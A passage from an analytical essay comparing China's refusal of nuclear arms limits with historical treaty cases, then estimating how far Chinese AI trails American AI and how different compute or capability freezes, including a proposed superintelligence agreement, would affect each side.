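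Some American supporters of New START shared this suspicion. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Moscow Times (2020) that the administration was using China's lack of interest as a "cynical excuse" to let the treaty expire.

Beijing could have tested this suspicion at little risk by accepting. If the Americans had no proposal, they would have had to admit it in front of Russia and would have lost their excuse. China did have a reason to hesitate, since attending might have implied that it accepted a place among the "three largest" nuclear powers, a category Fu considered ridiculous. It was also not as silent as Washington claimed. Fu said he had exchanged several letters with Billingslea and spoken to him by telephone. He said he had also proposed a video meeting because of the pandemic, but that Billingslea had insisted on meeting in person.

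Biden's extension of New START in 2021 was a better test, because the treaty was then no longer at stake. Beijing still did not join three-way talks. Fu had told Kommersant that China refused because of the difference in arsenal size, and that America's withdrawals had damaged its credibility as a negotiator. Beijing's continued refusal is consistent with the difference in size mattering more than the withdrawals.

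Zhao wrote in 2018 that many Chinese strategists regarded arms control as a game of power politics and believed that both Washington and Moscow had secretly prepared to leave the INF Treaty long before it ended. He thought this cynicism was a fundamental obstacle to any treaty that included China. He also told Beijing that it could no longer rely on limits between the United States and Russia, and that it should consider whether cooperation might protect it better than more weapons.

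### Which objections would survive parity

Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, written after the Shenzhen summit, argues that China will not negotiate until it reaches parity. It predicts that China will first aim for about 1,780 warheads, roughly the number that the United States and Russia each keep ready for use, and will reach that number around 2035. A freeze at that point would keep the three countries equal in ready warheads, although the United States and Russia would still have many more in storage.

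With an arsenal of that size, China would have less to fear from missile defence and from publishing its numbers, since hundreds of warheads would probably survive a first strike. A much larger American system could make missile defence a worry again. Inspections would still be awkward at bases that held both nuclear and conventional missiles.

A stronger China would still have the same objection to a ban on land-based missiles, because that objection depends on geography and on Taiwan. It would also still disagree with the United States over first use and American alliances. It would probably still distrust Washington, though it might worry less about what would happen if the United States left another treaty.

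Parity would also give Washington its own objection to a common ceiling, based on the size of the arsenals. The United States would face two rivals, each with about as many ready warheads as it had, and would be outnumbered two to one if China and Russia acted together. It might then ask for a higher limit than either of them, or want British and French weapons left out of the count, and Beijing would have little reason to agree.

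## What waiting has brought states that were behind

China refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal while expanding it from about 290 warheads in January 2019, the year the United States left the INF Treaty, to about 620 in January 2026. The Soviet Union also turned down proposals that would have kept it behind, and later signed an agreement on better terms. Japan, by contrast, agreed in 1922 to a smaller battle fleet than Britain and the United States.

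### China's warheads since 2019

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates China's arsenal as of January each year. The Pentagon gives its own estimate in an annual report to Congress, usually late in the year.

| Year | SIPRI, January | Change | Pentagon's report that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | | |
| 2020 | 320 | +30 | low 200s |
| 2021 | 350 | +30 | |
| 2022 | 350 | 0 | over 400 |
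| 2023 | 410 | +60 | over 500 |
| 2024 | 500 | +90 | over 600 |
| 2025 | 600 | +100 | low 600s |
| 2026 | 620 | +20 | |

SIPRI's *Nuclear weapon modernization continues but the outlook for arms control is bleak* (2020) mentions only a "significant modernization" of China's arsenal. SIPRI's *Global nuclear arsenals grow as states continue to modernize* (2021) added "and expansion". The arsenal grew fastest in 2023 and 2024, when it gained about 190 warheads in total. Growth slowed to about 20 warheads in 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

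*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also counts 620 warheads. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both estimates, so neither independently confirms the other. They can get from the missiles they observe to the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of those silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Without the 160 warheads, China would have about 460, and its growth since 2020 would be less than half as large.

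Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also building 30 silos for older, liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains further south-east. Researchers outside government revealed the three fields in 2021.

The American stockpile hardly changed in these years. SIPRI's *Världens kärnvapenarsenaler i januari 2024* (2024) put it at 3,708 warheads in both 2023 and 2024, and the estimate for 2026 is 3,700. The United States had about 12 warheads for each Chinese one in 2020, nine in 2023 and six in 2026. If retired American warheads are included, the ratio fell from 18:1 to 8:1. The United States is still about 3,080 warheads ahead, down from roughly 3,500 in 2020.

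Other measures of the gap differ widely. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads and China perhaps 34. But China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 475 to 400. American officials who argue that China is catching up tend to cite launchers, and Chinese officials can cite deployed warheads to dispute this.

### The projections for 2030 and 2035

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had 620 in January 2026, so it would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030. That is close to its pace in 2023 and 2024 but nearly five times its pace in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. The same line reaches 1,500 in 2035, a projection the Pentagon published in 2022 and has since left out of its reports.

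American officials have overestimated China's future nuclear arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice as many as the Pentagon counted that year.

China's supply of bomb material may also slow its buildup. It has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for perhaps 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more to go far beyond that. Two new reactors could supply the plutonium. China says they are civilian, and early in 2026 it was unclear whether the first was generating electricity. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) nevertheless calls the projection for 2030 increasingly plausible.

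Some American predictions go much further. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2025 that China was expected to at least triple its stockpile by 2035, and in October Donald Trump said that China would be equal to the United States in five years. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) includes both remarks. To match the American stockpile by late 2030, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, and by SIPRI's count it has never added much more than 100 in a year. Even 1,500 warheads would be only about 40% of the current American stockpile.

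### What a freeze in 2020 would have cost China

If China had accepted a freeze on warheads in 2020, it would have had about 300 fewer warheads in 2026 by SIPRI's figures, or about 400 fewer by the Pentagon's. If the projections are right, the difference would grow to 680 by 2030 and 1,180 by 2035. The freeze would have made almost no difference to the US stockpile by 2026, since that stockpile did not grow.

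The silos may have mattered more to Beijing than the warheads. China began work on the three fields a month before Trump appointed Marshall Billingslea to negotiate, and eight months before Fu Cong told a European conference that China's policy ruled out a large expansion. A freeze on launchers would have stopped the digging almost as soon as it started. To aim two warheads at each of the 350 new silos, the United States would need 700, about half of the roughly 1,370 it has on ballistic missiles. It would need nearly as many even if most of the silos were empty, unless it could tell which ones.

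So a freeze would have hurt China badly, particularly at that time. Chinese leaders knew this, which may help explain why they refused even to attend a first meeting. American negotiators probably did not know how bad the timing was, at least from public sources.

### Whether China can now get a better deal

China's forces are clearly stronger than in 2020, but there is little evidence that it could get a better agreement. At most, it has more to offer. In 2020 a limit on China would have seemed to give Washington little, because almost nobody there knew how fast the arsenal would grow. A limit at today's level might prevent China from adding 400 warheads by 2030. China could also offer to leave silos empty, which would be a much smaller concession than scrapping missiles.

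China may have reduced its demands, from the equal arsenals Fu called for to the US cut of 2,000 warheads that Trump says Chinese officials have requested. A state with 620 warheads can settle for a smaller cut than a state with 320. But the United States has not publicly offered any cut, so China's stronger forces have not yet won it a concession.

China is also worse off in one respect without an agreement. With New START gone, the United States can move warheads from storage onto its missiles without building new ones. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that the United States could add 616 warheads this way, about twice as many as China has built since 2020.

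China may not be interested in a deal yet. Korda notes the Pentagon's finding that China has "no appetite" for broader arms control talks. If China isn't interested, its bargaining position will stay untested until it makes an offer or answers one.

### Why China built, and what it has cost

The simplest explanation is that China wanted more of its missiles to survive an attack and get through American defences. The new fields are deeper inside the country than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. China also has satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

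US missile defence explains why China continued its build-up better than why it started. In 2020 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, enough to stop a small attack at most. Chinese planners may have expected many more. Trump did order a nationwide missile shield in January 2025, but that was almost five years after China began digging missile silos.

A second explanation is Taiwan. The Pentagon believes Beijing would consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat there threatened the Communist Party's survival. It also believes China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. These would suit regional missiles like the DF-26. But only about 100 of China's 620 warheads are for regional missiles, and more than 400 are for intercontinental ones. The intercontinental missiles might also deter Washington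 from joining a war over Taiwan, so the numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish this motive from the first.

The third is status. Chinese military doctrine gives nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", which Kristensen and colleagues read as a hint that Beijing thinks these weapons shape the global balance of power. A government seeking prestige from its arsenal would presumably want people to see it. China did parade new nuclear missiles through Beijing in September 2025, but it has barely acknowledged the silo fields. *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese defence ministry still insisted that China kept its forces at the minimum it needed.

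I find the first explanation the most convincing, though all three could be partly true. It matters which is strongest because a country worried about surviving an attack will at some point have enough missiles, while one that wants equal status will want as many as its rival.

In SIPRI's *States invest in nuclear arsenals as geopolitical relations deteriorate* (2023), Kristensen says it is "increasingly difficult" to reconcile China's build-up with its claim to want only a minimum nuclear force. The build-up has also given American supporters of a larger arsenal their best argument. According to SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), they want the United States to respond to China by putting more warheads on its existing launchers, reactivating empty ones and adding new shorter-range nuclear weapons.

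One such weapon, a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, could significantly increase the American stockpile for the first time since 1996, depending on which warhead the Pentagon chooses. China is only one reason for the missile. Trump's first administration proposed it in 2018 largely in response to Russia, including Russia's breach of the INF Treaty.

China has also had trouble at home. Corrupt contractors supplied silo lids that did not work, and Xi Jinping removed the commander of the Rocket Force and many other officers. If China plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon believes, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that China has adopted such a plan, and note that the United States and Russia have had similar arrangements for decades.

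### Refusing a limit before the first bomb

In June 1946, the Soviet Union faced the most extreme version of China's problem. The United States had about nine atomic bombs and nobody else had any. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control everything in the world that could be used to make a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. No great power could veto the authority's punishment of violators. The United States would scrap its bombs only after the system was working.

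Moscow's counter-proposal reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and would discuss controls separately. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because Moscow could block it in the Security Council.

Baruch's terms would have left both countries without bombs, but Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built one, while American scientists would still have known how. If the agreement had broken down, the United States could have rearmed first. Stalin had already made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

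By refusing, the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly within three years, but took much longer to catch up. Five months after the Soviet test, Harry Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union was still far behind in weapons that could reach the other side's territory.

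By 1963 the Soviet Union was one of the countries setting the limits. That August it joined the United States and Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three had carried out more than 500 tests between them, and the treaty let them continue underground, where testing was harder for a country new to it. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a "big fraud" and demanded the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, as Moscow had in 1946.

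China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb less than three years later. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France, which had started testing in 1960, also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974.

China took a serious risk by waiting. In July 1963 an American envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev was not interested. If he had been, China might have lost its nuclear plants because it was close to a bomb but did not yet have one.

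The Soviet refusal in 1946 and China's in 1963 resemble each other more than either resembles China's refusal in 2020. The earlier limits would have left the country that refused them with no usable bomb, while China already had 320 warheads in 2020. Going from no bombs to a few is probably worth more than any later increase.

### SALT I and the 1996 test ban

The Soviet Union's next refusal is a closer match. In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the proposal, complaining that it would bring inspection without disarmament, and continued to build up its arsenal.

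Eight years later, in May 1972, the Soviet Union accepted a freeze when Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon signed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements. One agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles for five years. It left the United States with 1,710 and the Soviet Union with about 2,350, because the freeze included Soviet launchers still under construction. The other agreement restricted missile defences on both sides.

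The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more than twice as many warheads on its long-range forces, because it had begun to put several on one missile. It also had many more bombers. The freeze covered neither warheads nor bombers. "Near parity" in 1972 meant roughly that each side was ahead in something, and each could accept the numbers by concentrating on its own strengths.

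By waiting from 1964 to 1972, Moscow got a freeze that kept it ahead in launchers instead of far behind, but it had to spend heavily on construction for eight years. Congress responded by insisting that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and the next agreement, SALT II of 1979, set a common ceiling.

SALT I may also have had causes that had little to do with parity. Soviet leaders were worried about China, which they had fought on the border in 1969, and Nixon wanted a foreign policy success before an election. The two governments might have agreed on something even if the Soviet Union had been somewhat further behind.

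China kept testing nuclear weapons during negotiations on the test ban it signed in 1996. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions in January 1994. The United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing, but China conducted two tests a year from 1994 to 1996, the last on 29 July 1996. It announced a moratorium starting the next day and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

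China stopped testing far short of parity, with 45 nuclear tests against more than 1,000 by the United States and more than 700 by the Soviet Union. But it had used its last series to work on smaller warheads. Kristensen and colleagues write that the tests of the 1990s partly supported development of the warhead now on the DF-31 family of intercontinental missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that those missiles account for about 254 of China's 620 warheads. If China had stopped testing when the talks began, it might have had to build its present force around a less suitable warhead.

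The treaty ended the large tests, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. The public evidence for Washington's charge that China conducted a test in June 2020 is inconclusive. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause, and a Norwegian monitoring centre said the data did not rule out a small earthquake.

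### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the case that fits worst, because Japan was behind and accepted a limit that kept it behind. The treaty set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy accepted still less. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had based the ratio on the ships that each navy had already built or was building, so the treaty was close to a freeze, combined with scrapping.

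Japanese admirals thought they needed at least 70% of American naval strength to defend the western Pacific against the United States. Japan accepted 60%, partly because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that its delegates could settle for that. In exchange, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, neither could easily use its whole fleet near Japan.

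The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he expected Japan to end up with a smaller share later without a treaty. The navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan whenever Congress chose to pay for it.

He seems to have been right for about a decade. The United States did not build all the ships it was allowed, so Japan's position was better than the ratio suggested. But many naval officers thought the ratio humiliating, and their anger grew when another treaty in 1930 extended a similar limit to heavy cruisers. That November a nationalist shot and fatally wounded the prime minister who had approved it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

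Once Japan was free of the naval treaties, it built the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, the largest battleships in history. By late 1941 it had also raised its total naval strength to about 70% of America's, the ratio its admirals had wanted 20 years earlier. But Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, and Japanese planners estimated that the ratio would drop to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. That forecast was one reason the Japanese navy was willing to go to war in 1941 instead of later.

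The Washington treaty held for nearly 15 years from its signature, three times as long as the SALT I freeze was meant to last. Japan did eventually leave, and one can read this as evidence that unequal limits do not last. But Japan's experience after 1936 supports Katō's judgement better than his critics', because a race against a much richer country left Japan further behind.

### Whether parity is what matters

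Of these cases, only the Soviet Union in 1972 clearly fits the idea that a state signs when it has caught up. China signed the test ban in 1996 with a small fraction of the American arsenal, once it had tested the warheads it wanted. Japan signed for 60% of the American capital-ship tonnage. A trailing state may instead accept a limit when it has enough for its main purpose, or when it expects the gap to widen without one. If so, China might agree to limits before it reaches parity, for example once it has filled its silos and trusts its early-warning system. It might also agree sooner if it became convinced that the United States was about to pull far ahead.

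These cases can't prove that, because there are only five and China and the Soviet Union account for four of them. They also aren't independent, since Chinese officials knew how the Soviet Union had fared after 1946. And it is easy to claim afterwards that a state had "enough for its main purpose". That would be a real explanation only if someone could say in advance how much a state would consider enough, and nobody could confidently do that for China today.

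The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember the refusals of 1946 and 1963 because the Soviet Union and China went on to build the bomb. States that refused a limit and then fell further behind, or gave up, are less likely to appear in a list like this. For example, Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, proposed in 1912 and again in 1913 that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year. Germany, which had the smaller fleet, turned him down and was still behind when the war began in 1914.

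## How far China trails in AI, and what different freezes would fix in place

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, but Chinese state media put the difference in performance at only 2.7%. A freeze could fix one of these gaps in time, compute or performance while another kept changing.

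### Months, points and chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Scores for single models are rough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the 152.0 scored by GPT-5.2, the flagship model OpenAI released in December. A lag averaged over three years is therefore more reliable than one calculated from a single release.

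A lag of this kind is backward-looking. It measures the time since the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute and talent the follower will have.

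Epoch AI also dates models by public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, but only for hacking skills and only for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek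 V4-Pro did worse in the simulation, finishing behind an American model that was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking.

In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so these results suggest China was catching up. But AISI warns that they cannot be applied to other skills, and they leave out Chinese models that are not open-weight, such as Qwen3-Max. AISI also could not tell whether Chinese labs would match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later British and American test suggests they had not yet matched it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

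Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That comparison includes models from any country, so it is not an update of the seven-month figure.

The 2.7% figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index report for 2026. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, presents it as the "overall performance gap". According to War on the Rocks, it is the gap on a single leaderboard, Arena, down from 17% in 2023. Arena users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. A percentage gap in these ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the leader were rated 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and by the chess formula the leader would win about 56 of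 every 100 votes. Many users would therefore barely notice the difference, but a small gap in user votes is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard tasks such as AI research.

The gap looks much larger on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers a wide range of tests. In late November 2026 the best American model (Claude Fable 5.2) scored 65 and the best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) scored 47, which is 28% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

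The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The lead is only about a year because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months.

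A country can also be short of chips and still have enough to train one very good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect a single training run. China's shortage would then mainly limit how many experiments its labs can run and how many customers they can serve.

### How much China relies on American models

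IFP's 13-month figure is nearly twice the lag that Epoch AI measured. IFP thinks distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, recovers about 6.5 of those months. At about three months per doubling, that is like having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

Distillation takes little compute because a follower can train on the leader's solutions and skip much of the trial and error that produced them. American labs increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from what works. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, this takes more than half of the American firms' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one distillation experiment, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from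 its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Chinese labs seem to do this with American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. But Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress came from distillation. A more independent review by Reuters of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describes the review, also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

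Distillation is only one form of diffusion. According to ChinaTalk, a lab a few months behind can also copy efficiency methods the leaders have already proved, buy specialised training data after the price has fallen, and read about new techniques. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any diffusion. Saif Khan, an American analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

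Some of the best evidence that copying helps Chinese companies catch up comes from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that paraphrases him as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, but his argument assumes that copying does narrow the gap.

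There are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimates, though. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind IFP's figure useful but scarce, and part of it comes from experiments like DeepSeek's, in which the student was a small model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines how Chinese labs used their access to Claude and finds the impact "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent labs distil because they lack data, while China's big technology companies have plenty of their own and would suffer less if distillation stopped. Chinese labs have also made important discoveries themselves, particularly in making models more efficient. ChinaTalk replies that labs with little compute are unlikely to find such improvements faster than labs with a lot of it, and that Chinese discoveries help American labs too.

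Ending distillation would not stop AI capabilities from spreading either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

American companies' defences against distillation offer a rough test of the estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and try harder to detect distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of 90–99% in the data that distillers collect. If IFP is right and the measures last, the Chinese lag should move towards a year, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Tom's Hardware already reports an estimate of nine months, up from three to six in September. But the US government also made it harder for Chinese firms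 to rent chips abroad that autumn, and Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates its index, so the increase cannot be attributed to the defences alone.

The economist Gan (2026) gets a much higher figure from a formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where diffusion accounts for 81% of the initial progress of a follower six months behind. Gan measures capability on an index where 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the leader is at 0, the follower is at about −0.058. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap, which at first adds 0.0062 to the follower's score, while the follower's own research adds 0.0014.

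Gan chose these rates to fit assumptions about the lag and how long the follower would take to close it, so the 81% follows from those assumptions rather than from measurement. Gan's figure is the share of the follower's current speed that comes from the leader, whereas IFP estimated how many months distillation takes off the lag. Following the United States probably saves China several months, but there is little evidence for the often repeated claim that it halves the gap.

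### Four kinds of freeze

Suppose a freeze had started at the end of 2025, when the leading American model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese models scored about 145. Suppose also that American labs had 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs.

| Design | Who is bound | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at present capability | Both at once | 9 points for as long as the freeze lasts |
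| Both stop at the leader's level | The US at once; China only when it reaches 154 | None in capability if China catches up; compute may still be 16 to 1 |
| Compute stocks frozen | Both, when they want more chips | 16 to 1 in compute; models keep improving |
| One compute limit for every training run | Anyone who wants a larger run | Depends on the limit; the US can still do more runs |

Stopping at present capability is the AI version of the nuclear freeze that Beijing refused. The difference in capability would stay the same, but the lag in months would grow. After a year, China would be where the United States had been 19 months earlier, up from seven, although neither had advanced. This freeze would also be hard to draft. Negotiators would need a measure of capability that both sides accepted, and existing measures give gaps as different as 2.7% and 28%. They would also have to decide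 whether to count unreleased models. If they did, the United States would probably lock in a larger lead than the public scores suggest.

China would do better under a common ceiling set at the leader's level. Its labs could keep doing research and copying American models until they reached 154. Zhang's worry that copying never lets a follower overtake would matter less, because neither country could go past the ceiling. But American companies could still restrict access to their models, and copying helps less as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

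Equal models would not make the two countries equally strong, because the United States, with 16 times the compute, could run far more copies of its models for companies, scientists or the military. Efficient Chinese models would offset some of this advantage. At advertised prices, one of AISI's network attack tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

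A freeze on compute stocks looks like the worst of the four for China, because it locks in China's main disadvantage and lets the United States keep improving its models. It would also do the least for safety, since both countries could go on training more capable AI. But China might still prefer it to no freeze if the gap in compute would otherwise grow. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. Washington announced new restrictions on those chips on 16 November 2026. If these cut off most of the supply, the ratio of American to Chinese compute could rise well above 16 to 1. Japan's navy minister accepted a limit of 60% of the American fleet in 1922 for a similar reason.

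China could also make better use of a fixed stock of compute by putting most of it into one project. *Why America Wins*, a projection by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed that China would do this by 2027 while American compute stayed divided among competing companies. The ratio of Chinese to American compute would not change, but the largest Chinese project would be closer in size to the largest American one.

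Better algorithms would also help, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that the compute needed might fall sixtyfold per year. A commenter there thinks that estimate is too high but that a threefold fall per year is too low. With a threefold fall, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about two and a half years to reach the results the leader could get at the start. With a sixtyfold fall, it would need eight months. The leader would be using the same improvements during that time.

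The effect of a single limit on the size of training runs would depend on where it was set. Labs measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its much less certain estimates for two American models are 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. A limit of 10²⁶ would stop another Grok 4 but let DeepSeek train on 25 times as much compute as it used for R1. A limit of 10²⁴ would stop both countries from starting new runs as large as any of these three. If each country could keep using the models it already had, the lower limit would preserve much of the American lead, even though the same rule applied to both.

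### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The lower number comes from a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

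Better algorithms would let labs do more within the limit, so the coalition would also restrict research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating easier. It would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities. The halt might last for decades.

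This would apply the same compute limit to every training run, but it would come close to freezing capability at its present level, because the limit is only a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used for R1 and existing AI applications would stay in use. The United States would keep using better models and would probably have more chips to run them on. Chinese labs might narrow the gap by training small models on the outputs of American ones, unless the research restrictions or the American companies prevented it.

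China would get some valuable concessions in return. American labs could no longer use their extra compute to train larger models, and China could check this for itself. The two countries would also be the first members of the council in charge of the agreement, which would give China more standing than it was offered in nuclear talks. But China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres and give up most frontier research while it was still behind.

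Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That is true of the lead the United States could have built by training larger models, but less true of the lead it already has. The wording may therefore make the agreement harder to sell in Washington than it should be.

The thresholds are negotiable, so Beijing could ask for a higher one. A limit of 10²⁵ would still rule out another GPT-5 while letting Chinese labs train models with two and a half times the compute used for R1. Scher and colleagues would probably resist, because they deliberately set the limit low. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model.

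### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, is slower. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Research would become transparent.

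This is closer to a common ceiling than to a freeze at present capability, because the pause would start at a level neither country has reached yet. China would have the six years between the agreement and the pause to catch up. Transparent research would help it even more, because it could read about advances it now has to reconstruct or copy.

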